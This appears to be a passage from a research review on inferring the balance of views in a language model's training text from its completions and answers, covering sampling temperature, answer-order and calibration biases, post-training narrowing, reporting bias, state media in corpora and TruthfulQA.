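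Samples also have to be drawn at a temperature of 1, the only setting that leaves the trained model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make likely tokens even likelier, and higher ones even out the probabilities. If two single-token answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70, the less likely one appears in 23% of samples at a temperature of 0.7 and 36% at 1.5.

A low temperature distorts completion rates more when one view can be worded in more ways than the other. Suppose the lay view has three wordings with probabilities of 0.20 each, and the expert view has one with a probability of 0.40. At a temperature of 1, 60% of samples give the lay view. At 0.5, 43% do, and at zero the model always gives the expert view.

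Another common setting, nucleus sampling, discards the least likely tokens at each step. It is unsuitable here because it can remove a minority view whose first word is rare. It did produce text that resembled human writing more closely than the other methods Liu and colleagues tried when they used infini-gram to compare generated text with a corpus.

Very rare continuations are hard to measure even at the right temperature. If the true rate is 1%, a sample of 200 will contain about two lay completions, and could easily contain none or five. Adding up the probabilities of the lay wordings avoids this sampling error but depends on the model's smallest probabilities, which are often unreliable. If the probability of each of 20 lay wordings is 0.001 too high, the total is 2 percentage points too high. That error is minor when the true rate is 30%, but it turns a rate of 1% into 3%. Completion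 rates are therefore better for showing which of two common views leads than for showing that a view is almost absent.

### Chat data and generalisation

Some base models have trained on text that resembles chatbot conversations, which could make them answer a question as an assistant would. Some of this text comes from the web. Šekrst found no copies of "as an AI language model" in the Pile, whereas Dolma contains 0.28 copies per billion tokens. The sample conversations used to turn OLMo 2 into a chat model contain about 2,664 copies per billion tokens.

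A small amount of such data can have a large effect. Šekrst measured the probability that the 1-billion-parameter model would continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings". It rose from 0.0013 after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining to 0.246 after training on about 0.65 billion tokens of conversations.

The instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining could likewise change its completions, even though developers still call it a base model. Using the last version from before midtraining is safer when developers publish intermediate versions, as they do for OLMo 2. Comparing that version with the finished base model would also show how much the later data changed the rates. For models without published intermediate versions, openings that look like ordinary web pages are probably less affected than openings that look like a user's question.

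A completion rate can also reflect text about other subjects. If a corpus never mentions a particular GM crop, t is undefined for claims about it, but a base model will still complete a sentence about the crop's safety. The model may draw on text about other crops or natural food in general.

Training on opinions can produce this kind of generalisation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes post-training models on mixtures of different groups' opinions. When a group's opinions made up more of the mixture, the models agreed with that group more often, even on questions that weren't in the training data. When the models answered without reasoning first, their agreement also changed by more than the mixture did, including on questions they had trained on. Pretraining may not exaggerate majorities in the same way, but the result is a reason not to assume that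 a model reproduces the proportions in its text. If the corpus is open, a search can at least show whether it contains the claim.

### Checking completions against an open corpus

Researchers can measure how accurate completion rates are when a model's training data is public. The quickest check is to count phrases. Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of the next token by dividing the number of times it follows an opening by the number of times the opening occurs. If "GM food is" occurs 20,000 times in the corpus and is followed by "safe" 1,000 times, the model should give "safe" a probability of about 0.05.

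This works only for short openings, because long ones rarely occur word for word in the corpus. When an opening has no match, Liu and colleagues drop words from the front until the rest has one. For a prompt such as "From the encyclopedia entry: GM food is", that could remove the words that identify the context.

A fuller check would use whole documents. For perhaps 50 questions with a wide range of text shares, the researcher would draw a random sample of the documents that take a side and cut each one off just before that point. The model would continue each opening several times at a temperature of 1, and the same classifier would label the completions and the original endings. Random sampling gives the contexts their correct weights. Ideally the model would not have trained on these documents, since it might have memorized their endings.

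The researcher should then repeat the test with openings written without looking at the corpus, because only this kind is available when the training text is secret. The difference between the two sets of results would show how much error comes from choosing the wrong contexts.

The actual levels matter as well as the correlation. If a model's completion rate were always 0.25 + 0.5t, it would correlate perfectly with t, but it would be 0.70 when t was 0.90 and 0.30 when t was 0.10.

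No published study seems to have done this for disputed factual claims. The political study by Ceron and colleagues is the closest in subject. In its revised version, the stances of the Olmo 3 base model correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining data, compared with 0.88 for Falcon 2, which trained on RefinedWeb. These correlations are based on eight policy issues and don't show whether a model expresses a stance as often as its training data does. The models also responded to policy statements instead of continuing documents, a format that base models often struggled with, and Pythia gave many invalid answers.

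*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compares levels in model output and training text, but for features of style, such as bullet points and the phrase "in conclusion". Of 24 features, 15 differed by more than 10% between a small Pythia model's output and a sample of the Pile, and 18 differed by that much between a small OLMo model's output and Dolma. Mahapatra attributes this partly to the prompts, which called for formal explanations, whereas the corpora contain every kind of writing. That would be another case of the problem of context weights. However, Mahapatra sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would change the frequencies by itself, and a 10% tolerance is strict for rare features, so it's unclear from this study how much of the mismatch comes from the models.

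Šekrst's data allow a similar comparison for two short phrases. In Dolma, which is close to OLMo 2's training data, "I don't have access" is 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings". After "As an AI language model, I don't have", the base model made "access" about 740 times as likely as "feelings", which is more than 20 times the ratio in Dolma. The words "As an AI language model" probably account for some of the difference, since the Dolma counts include everything that people say they don't have access to.

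The best evidence on how closely completion rates match shares of the training text comes from Krestnikov's artificial corpora, where the shares of correct and incorrect solutions are known. His larger models nearly matched those shares when the errors were coherent, but gave correct solutions too much probability when the errors were random.

No one has run the full check on ordinary text, so the size of the error is unknown. If the error is about 10 percentage points on most questions, a completion rate of 0.57 would not show which view is more common in a secret corpus, but a rate of 0.90 would.

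## Zero-shot answer frequencies

The easiest way to guess what an undisclosed corpus contains is to ask the model questions directly instead of having it continue document openings. A researcher poses a question such as "Is genetically modified food safe to eat?" with no examples in the prompt, measures how often the model gives the lay answer, and treats this zero-shot frequency as a sign of which view is more common in the training text. The method works on almost any model, including chat models whose developers publish neither the base model nor the data, but it gives the most indirect estimate.

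### From answers to a share

The researcher can ask the question a few hundred times and classify the replies, or ask once and read the probabilities of the possible next tokens. For a question with two answers,

lay share = P(lay) ÷ [P(lay) + P(expert)]

Each P is the total probability of an answer family, such as "No", "no" and the same words with a space in front. For the question above, "No" is the lay answer. If the "No" family has a probability of 0.36 and the "Yes" family 0.24, the lay share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.60. The remaining 0.40 of the probability may belong to evasive replies such as "It depends", in which case m is only 0.36 and the lay share is the better figure to compare with t. But a reply that begins with "It" may take a side later, so the researcher should sample full replies whenever much of the probability lies outside the two families.

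### Correcting for order, wording and favourite words

Many studies list the answers as lettered options and read the probabilities a model assigns to the letters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) did this with 25 questions from a US census survey in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. All 43 models they tested showed a substantial bias linked to the letter A, which was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

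The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. If the lay share is 0.80 when the lay answer is option A and 0.30 when it is option B, the average is 0.55. Averaging can remove a bias toward one letter, but it can't make the model's choice depend on what the options say. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over all orders, the base models' answers were close to an even split, even though people's answers to some of the questions, such as whether they gave birth in the past 12 months, are very lopsided. A lay share of 0.55 may therefore mean that the training text is divided, or that the model's choice of letter had little to do with the options.

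*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models answering yes-or-no questions in English lean towards "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. Asking the reversed question as well reveals this bias. Suppose "No" has a share of 0.60 for "Is GM food safe?" and 0.70 for "Is GM food unsafe?". The lay view that GM food is unsafe then has a share of 0.60 on the first question and 0.30 on the second. Its average share is 0.45, slightly below the expert view's 0.55.

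Reversing a question's wording may not reverse the model's answers, though. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), switching between "allow" and "forbid" in survey questions shifted the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by about 60 points on average. It is safer to write several paraphrases in each direction and report how much the answers differ.

A model may also favour an answer word before it has seen any question. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They replaced the text under test with a blank such as "N/A" and recorded how probable each answer still was. In one prompt for rating film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% for "N/A". The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after the blank, then rescales the results to add up to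 one. (With log probabilities, this is a subtraction.) If "Yes" had the same 0.618 after a blank question and 0.70 after the real one, its corrected share would be

(0.70 ÷ 0.618) ÷ [(0.70 ÷ 0.618) + (0.30 ÷ 0.382)] = 0.59

Zhao and colleagues used the correction to improve accuracy, which rose by up to 30 percentage points. They traced part of the model's bias toward certain answers to pretraining. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose a topic correlated at 0.67 with how often the topic's name appears in Google's Ngrams data.

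The choice of blank affects the estimate of t. Blanking the whole question harmlessly removes a general preference for "Yes". Blanking only the subject ("Is N/A safe to eat?") is riskier. If most text about food describes it as safe, "Yes" will be very probable after the blanked question, and the corrected share will measure whether GM food gets more or less approval than other food. The corrected share could then rank a minority view first, as the correction by Holtzman and colleagues can. "N/A" is also not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. When "N/A" replaces both sentences, the model favours the answer that it does, which is reasonable because the two are identical.

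### The pull of famous answers

A model may also choose an answer because the name is familiar. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested this on 12,210 questions from four existing datasets. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate 20 wrong answers to each question and measured every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They built six versions of each question, which test the same fact with different wrong options. The baseline version has three random wrong answers. The "popular trap" has the three most popular wrong answers, all more popular than the correct one, and a reverse version has three that are less popular than the correct one. The other versions use a graded series, a single famous option, and "None of the above" as the correct choice. The main experiments covered 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion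 parameters.

According to the abstract, models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time in the trap. The detailed results show that this figure is for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one dataset, and counts choices of either of the two most popular options. On the same questions, the figure was 52% for Llama-3-8B and 45% for Phi-4. DeepSeek's errors did cluster on famous names. It was wrong on 68.9% of the questions, so if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, only 46% of its answers would have been one of the two most popular.

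Abdallah and colleagues rely mainly on the correlation between whether a model is correct and how popular its chosen option is. On that dataset, this correlation averaged −0.23 across the 22 models at baseline, −0.86 in the trap and +0.20 in the reverse version. Most of the −0.86 results from the design, because the correct answer in the trap is always the least popular option. If popularity is measured as each option's rank within its question, a model that guesses at random would have a correlation of about −0.77.

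Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it barely changed between the baseline and the trap, going from 44.9% to 45.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 31.2% to 31.1% for DeepSeek. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong answers can be easier to rule out, which might hide a tendency to choose them. Accuracy did fall for larger commercial models, from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 62.8% to 55.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

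Five models also first answered the questions without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, they chose the correct option in the trap only 52% of the time. Without baseline results for the same questions, it is unclear how much of this apparently large effect comes from popularity and how much from the multiple-choice format. In another check, about 29% of errors in the trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse version, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

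The proposed remedy, PopDebias, treats popularity as a prior that inflates an option's probability. It multiplies each probability by

1 − b × (the option's popularity ÷ the highest popularity in the question)

and rescales, then moves the result part of the way towards an even split. A small labelled sample, by default 10% of the questions, teaches the method how to set b. In the paper's worked example, the model gives 0.40 to a famous wrong answer and 0.20 to the correct one, and the correction changes these to 0.23 and 0.28. In the trap, accuracy rose by an average of 27.6 points across eight models, compared with 2.2 points in the reverse version.

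Some of this gain can't come from the models' knowledge. Falcon-7B rose from 26.5%, close to guessing, to 76.2%. When the least famous option is always correct, a rule that marks down famous options will select it even if the model's own answers are no better than chance. An estimate of t should leave this correction out anyway, because the correction is meant to remove the effect of exposure, which the estimate should measure.

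The study is more useful for testing whether Wikipedia page views track how familiar a name is to a model. Abdallah and colleagues measured familiarity as the average log probability per token that a model gives to a name with no question around it. The Spearman correlation between this measure and page views averaged 0.70 across the 22 models, ranging from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the largest. Page views are thus a fair stand-in for familiarity, which fits the finding that OLMo models' popularity judgements follow exposure. But they don't show which side of a dispute has more text, because a page about GM food attracts readers and writers from both sides.

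### Comparing answers with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern for comparing answer shares with surveys. They put 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, read the probabilities of the option letters, left out refusals and rescaled the rest. They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's. This is the smallest total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves along the scale of options, that turns one distribution into the other. Moving probability from "a great deal" to "not at all" therefore adds more to the distance than moving it to "a fair amount". To get their alignment score, they divided the distance for each question by its maximum, subtracted the result from one and averaged over questions. With two options and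 no refusals, the score for a question is 1 − |m − s|, so a model with an m of 0.30 would score 0.73 where s is 0.57.

The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and its newest model was further from the public as a whole than its base model. For people earning less than $30,000, the similarity score was 0.801 for the base model davinci and 0.692 for its feedback-trained descendant, text-davinci-003. On most questions, text-davinci-003 assigned a probability of more than 0.99 to a single option.

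Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the base models resembled each other because they had all trained on snapshots of the internet and so imitated similar groups of writers. If so, we could learn something about a base model's training text from its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer another explanation. A model whose answers are close to an even split will look most like whichever group is most evenly split, whatever the model trained on. They found that this accounted for the differences in how closely models matched each group, both in their census questions and in the opinion surveys that earlier studies had used. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and got similar results, but reordering the options would also leave a near-even split about the same.

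Later work has mostly confirmed the contrast between base and feedback-trained models. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared base models with polls and found that instruction-trained versions of recent open models still give answers further from the public's than the base versions do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as invented respondents. They ran 100 combinations of question and respondent 50 times each, and 57 of the combinations produced the same answer every time. When they pooled the answers of 100 respondents to each question, an average of 46% of the answers would have had to change to match the Pew results. Varying the order and wording between calls reduced this error by 21%.

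### How later training changes the answers

Jang and colleagues also looked for the stage of training at which this happens. They asked models to draw answers at random from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the fraction of draws that would have to change to match that distribution.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 0.236 |
| after sample conversations | 0.321 |
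| after preference data | 0.411 |
| after reinforcement learning | 0.442 |
| Qwen2.5 base | 0.203 |
| with further non-instruction training | 0.168 |
| instruction-trained | 0.540 |

The error grew at every stage after pretraining, while a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens without instructions did slightly better than the base model. These errors show that instruction training can push a model towards repeating one answer. They don't measure how far an answer share is from t, because following a stated distribution is a different task from reproducing the balance of the training text.

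Reading the probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as likely as the next, and recovering a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, when the service allows at most 2. If a chat model answers "Yes, it is safe" 200 times out of 200, the usual formula gives m a standard error of zero, even though t might be 0.05, 0.45 or even above one half.

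This narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can raise or lower a model's diversity towards the target, depending on the model and the data. Preference training is more of a worry. The same paper cites evidence that people who judge replies tend to prefer those that a base model was already likely to produce, even when the replies are equally correct. Preference training could therefore strengthen whichever answer was already most likely.

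Later training can also change how often a model answers at all. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on several hundred short replies to ordinary situations, such as a bus running late, written from the viewpoint of someone who feels incapable. The researchers then asked factual questions that the models had answered correctly before this training. These models said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite viewpoint, although both had the same pretraining text. If "I don't know" replaced half of a model's lay answers and half of its expert ones, m would halve, but the lay share of the remaining answers would stay the same.

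### An expert answer from mostly lay text

The share of a model's answers that express a view depends on the balance of the training text, what the model has learned about its sources, how it interprets the question, and which answers later training rewarded. In an invented example, 800 documents in a corpus assert that GM food is unsafe and 200 assert that it is safe, so the lay view's share of the text, t, is 0.80. Most of the 800 are forum posts and campaign pages that never pose the question. Only 40 of them ask whether GM food is safe and then answer, while 60 of the expert documents do, such as health agencies' question-and-answer pages. A base model that matches these frequencies will give the lay answer to the question 40% of the time.

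The developer then rewards correct answers to thousands of questions on other subjects. None of them mentions GM food, but the model becomes more likely to answer in the way that textbooks and health agencies do. Suppose this multiplies the odds of the expert answer by 20:

| Stage | Odds of lay to expert | Lay share |
|---|---|---|
| All text that takes a side | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Base model, asked directly | 2 to 3 | 0.40 |
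| After training for accuracy | 1 to 30 | 0.03 |

The finished model gives the expert answer 97% of the time, although four-fifths of the training text with a clear position supports the opposite answer. The model needed only enough expert text to learn the expert answer and the kind of source it comes from.

The interpretation of the question can also shift answers in the other direction. If training for caution leads a model to read "safe" as "free of any risk", it may answer "No" even when most of the text on the subject in its corpus describes GM food as no riskier than other food. Asking whether GM food is "less safe than conventional food" would make this less likely.

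A lay answer from a chat model is probably better evidence about its training text than an expert answer, because developers generally reward accuracy. A model that still gives the lay answer however the question is worded and the options are ordered may have seen too little expert text to learn from. But the people who judged its replies may also have held the lay view, and outsiders usually can't tell which happened.

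### Asking what most people believe

A researcher can instead ask the model what most people believe about GM food, or what most web pages say. This looks more direct, and it avoids the problem of a model always giving its own preferred answer. Jang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o once for the public's distribution of answers cut its error against the Pew results from 0.46 to 0.22. In the Pew survey that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error of 0.142 on this task, compared with 0.271 for an even split. Instruction-trained models were generally better at the task than their base models, except in the smallest pair they tested. This is the reverse of the result for simulated respondents.

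These estimates can still be badly wrong. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared the daily answers of nine model set-ups during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five major polls. All nine set-ups overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10–40%, while the errors for Donald Trump were 5–10%. Internet access did not correct these errors.

Models may also give the same answer when asked whether they agree with a statement and whether most people would. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models both questions about each of 4,407 statements. The two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on aphorisms. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree.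 This overlap may be fine for everyday statements, where the sensible answer is usually the popular one. But lay–expert questions are chosen because expert and popular answers differ, so a researcher should first check that the model's two answers differ on questions where polls show they should.

Even a model that passes this check has to estimate prevalence from what it learned in training. Training doesn't record how many documents support or oppose a claim. A news report that 57% of Americans consider GM food unsafe takes no side, so it doesn't count towards t, but a model would learn what the public thinks from text like this. If t were 0.30, a model that answered "57%" would match the survey but overestimate t.

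Telling a model to ignore published survey results is unlikely to help much. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) asked models to predict what people think others believe, using a prompt that told them to disregard any memorised survey results and treat the question as new. The instruction may have changed how the models answered, but it could not remove what they had learned from published surveys.

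Some evidence supports asking a model about web pages instead of people, at least for names. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave each a probability. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities closely matched how often the states' names occur in RedPajama, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 (zero would be a perfect match). When asked only to name a state, the model mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas. But a model could do well on this task by knowing which states are large and famous, without access to the frequencies in its training text. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for Claude's training data, which is secret.

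A better test would use an open model and claims for which researchers have measured both s and t and found that they differ widely. If the model's estimates of what web pages say follow s, it is probably drawing on reports of public opinion, and its answers would not help estimate t for a secret corpus.

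## Whether opinion surveys predict what the text says

Pollsters have already measured s for many questions, so estimating t would take far less work if we could predict it from s. Whether we can depends on who writes, what they choose to write down and who copies it.

### How much each side writes

Let e be the fraction of people who hold the expert view, just as s is the fraction who hold the lay view. If each person on the lay side writes an average of a documents asserting that view, and each person on the expert side writes an average of b documents, then

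t = (s × a) ÷ (s × a + e × b)

In Pew's 2014 survey, 57% of US adults said genetically modified food was unsafe to eat, and 37% held the expert view that it was safe. If people on both sides write the same amount on average, the popular view will make up 61% of the text that takes a side. The expert view becomes more common in the text if people who hold it write more than 1.54 times as much per person as people on the other side. If they write five times as much, the popular view's share falls to 24%.

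An average can hide large differences in how much people write. Among 1,000 people with these views, the 370 on the expert side would write 1,850 documents if each wrote five. If ten of them wrote 185 each and the rest wrote none, the total and t would be the same. But if one of those ten changed sides, t would rise from 0.24 to 0.31, while s would rise by only 0.001. Nobody seems to have counted the authors behind the text on a disputed claim, so a and b are unknown for GM food and probably for most other testbed questions.

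### What people leave unwritten

People also write about things out of proportion to how common they are. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. The table shows some of their examples, which come from Google's phrase counts for about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The counts for body parts include only those that follow "his", "her", "my" or "your".

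| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eye(s) | 18,455,030 | spleen | 47,216 | 391 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 | 15 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 | 6.3 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 | 3.9 |

Nearly everyone has a spleen, and most races have more losers than winners, but how often text mentions these things doesn't reflect how common they are. The distortion is even larger for crashes. In the United States in 2006, there were about 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash, but phrases about car crashes were only 2.9 times as common as phrases about plane crashes.

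Gordon and Van Durme's explanation is that writers leave out what readers already know and favour what readers will find interesting. Most of their examples are events or properties, so applying the idea to beliefs is an extrapolation. It suggests that writers may rarely state an expert view once it has become common knowledge. They may also rarely state a lay view that they take for granted, which would then appear mainly as an assumption. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. A recipe writer who recommends GM-free flour "to keep your family safe" assumes the lay view that GM food is unsafe without stating it, and a researcher who counts only explicit statements would miss it.

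When a mistaken belief is popular, people also have a reason to correct it in writing. Someone who begins an article with "contrary to popular belief" is stating the expert view because so many people hold the lay one. On questions where this happens often, t could even fall as s rises.

One of Gordon and Van Durme's examples does concern a factual belief. A program that extracts general claims from text found "the Earth may revolve around the Sun" 327 times and the reverse 126 times. If every extraction were an assertion, the wrong answer would have a t of 0.28. But they warn that such a claim can come from a fantastical text, or from the program misreading a sentence such as "It is not the case that…"

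The amount of text repeating or correcting a myth can be out of proportion to the number of people who believe it. In the sample of tweets about 5G and COVID-19 described earlier, about as many denounced the link as asserted it. This doesn't show how many people believed the theory, because people who had never heard of it, or didn't care, had no reason to tweet about it. There seems to be no general figure for how often people repeat myths compared with how often they correct them.

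### Institutions that publish at scale

A government or company can publish far more than any individual, and other sites may copy what it publishes. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how state control of the media affects models through their training data. They searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for five-word sequences that also appeared in news the Chinese state had scripted or curated.

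Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate was as high as 24%. The difference matters for estimating t because a publisher with a small share of a corpus can still supply much of the text on one subject.

To test whether state-coordinated text affects a model, researchers trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on more of it. After training on as few as 6,400 additional documents, the model gave a more pro-government response than the original nearly 80% of the time when prompted in Chinese. Training a model on one-sided text last probably changes its responses more than mixing the same documents into the whole corpus, so this result doesn't show how much the 3.1 million documents matter.

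The study doesn't measure the gap between s and t either, because it includes no survey of what people in China believe. A document that matches state media could also be quoting it to criticise it. But the match rates do show that one publisher's decisions can determine a large part of the text on a subject, regardless of how many people share its view.

Censorship, by contrast, removes text. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes a comparison by Yang and Roberts of Baidu Baike, a heavily censored online encyclopedia, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but blocked in China. They trained word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on the words that appear near them, on each encyclopedia. The Baidu Baike embeddings associated democracy, elections and collective action with more negative words. A poll of Chinese speakers would give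 a single s for both encyclopedias, even though their text differs in slant.

China is unlikely to be the only case. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million articles from state media, an average of nearly 900,000 per country.

### Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* makes the most direct comparison of people, documents and models, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting. In an existing survey, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans had chosen between two positions on each case, one of which matched the Court's decision. The researchers gave eight instruction-trained models the same choices, using six prompt formats and sampling five answers from each, and recorded how often each model chose the Court's position.

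They then used keywords, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties, to retrieve documents from five open corpora. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, rated each document's support for the decision from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly supportive), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each case.

The answers of two OLMo models correlated with the documents in Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57. Neither model's answers correlated significantly with those of the survey respondents. The answers of the two OLMo models and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR (another web corpus) than with the groups surveyed, according to the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable.

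The results for other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, and the difference was not significant. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole. BLOOMZ, which is multilingual, did not correlate significantly with any of the corpora closest to its training data.

With 32 cases, a correlation of 0.63 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.80. The correlation also can't show that OLMo learned its answers from its own corpus in particular, because Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR lean in similar directions. The study of eight policy issues has the same limitation.

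The comparison between the public and the documents is more relevant to whether s predicts t. The researchers report that the corpora's leanings differ from those of the respondents. In their published figures, public support for a decision is almost uncorrelated with the average rating of the Dolma documents about it. In about a dozen of the 32 cases, most of the public is on one side and the average document is on the other. For example, 78.8% of respondents agreed with the decision to allow lethal injection, but the documents averaged 2.25, on the opposing side of the scale. On the decision that employers can't fire people for being gay, 83.3% agreed and the documents averaged 4.75.

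The average rating is not the same as t. An average of 3 could mean that every document is neutral, or that half are strongly for the decision and half strongly against. The ratings are also noisy. On 60 documents, Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with one annotator's. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because the same ratings correlate at 0.63 with OLMo's answers.

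A more serious concern is that some ratings may run in the wrong direction. The paper's sample prompt asks whether a document supports letting state and local governments ban handguns, the position the Court rejected in that case. Some averages also look odd. Documents on whether state prosecutors could obtain Donald Trump's tax records average 1.51, which would mean strong opposition to a decision that went against him. If the researchers reversed the scale for the documents and the models' answers in some cases, but not for the survey, that alone could make the models correlate highly with the documents while neither correlates much with the public. Nothing in the paper suggests that the models' answers had this problem, but anyone relying on the near-zero correlation should first check all 32 prompts.

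Even if the scores are correct, the cases concern law and policy, where there is no expert answer of the kind a testbed needs. How closely text matches surveyed views may be very different for the facts of GM food than for opinions on the death penalty.

### Readers and the news they read

Earlier evidence suggests that text can track opinion when researchers match the text to the right people. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained separate copies of BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. They trained each copy on a week of coronavirus news from one outlet (CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio), using an average of 384 articles per copy.

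"Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion" compares survey answers with the predictions of BERT models further trained on text from particular news outlets. It turns questions from Pew surveys in spring 2020 into sentences with a gap, such as one saying that closing most businesses is "[blank]" to deal with the COVID-19 outbreak. To score each answer, it adds up the further-trained model's probabilities for the answer word and its synonyms, then divides by the probability from the original BERT. It compares this score with the fraction of people naming the outlet as their main news source who chose that answer.

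The correlation was 0.458, compared with 0.274 for BERT without any news training and 0.190 without the synonyms. The scores predicted answers better in groups where more people followed the news very closely. For surveys of consumer confidence, the overall correlation was only 0.104. It was 0.376 for questions about how the country's economy had changed, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed, which they would know without reading the news.

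Chu and colleagues stress that they did not measure causation. People may adopt views from an outlet or choose one that already shares their views. A more important limit for predicting t is that they knew which group read which outlet, whereas a pretraining corpus combines outlets by how much text they supply. If one outlet has ten times as many readers as another but both publish the same number of articles, a survey would give the first outlet's readers ten times the weight, while the corpus would weight the two outlets equally. The study makes it plausible that an audience's views correlate with the views in the text it reads, but it doesn't let anyone calculate t for a whole corpus from a national poll.

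### What TruthfulQA selects for

The standard collection of popular errors is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). Its 817 questions, such as "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", cover 38 categories. They are meant to provoke "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that have a high likelihood on the model's training distribution, so training rewards the model for giving them.

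Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely. They sampled several answers to each from the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They used that experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. They never surveyed people to find out how many held each false belief, or searched a corpus to find out how much text asserted it.

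Passing the filter is weak evidence about which answer the model is most likely to give. If the model gives a false answer 20% of the time and the researchers draw five samples (an invented number), there is a 67% chance that at least one is false, which would keep the question in the collection even though the model usually answers it correctly. In practice, GPT-3's most likely answers were usually false. On a scale where 1 means definitely true, they averaged 0.28 on the unfiltered questions and 0.21 on all the questions, which implies about 0.14 on the filtered ones.

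These scores still measure m, and the wording of a question may matter more than the overall balance of the text. GPT-3's answer to "Who really caused 9/11?" was the US government. Questions with the word "really" probably appear mostly on conspiracy sites, while the corpus as a whole probably attributes the attacks to al-Qaeda much more often. GPT-3 also answered that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from fiction, and that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, a superstition that many documents describe without asserting. In all these cases the model could favour the false answer even if t were well below 0.5.

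Some indirect evidence suggests that the errors come from the training text. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-J, which they had not used to filter the questions, made similar errors. So the false answers are probably common enough in some contexts for models to learn them, but the filter doesn't provide a value for t or show that the false answer is more common than the true one.

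In the best-known result, larger models were less truthful. The best model and prompt gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet. The table shows how GPT-3's answers changed with model size under the standard prompt.

| Parameters | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
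| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

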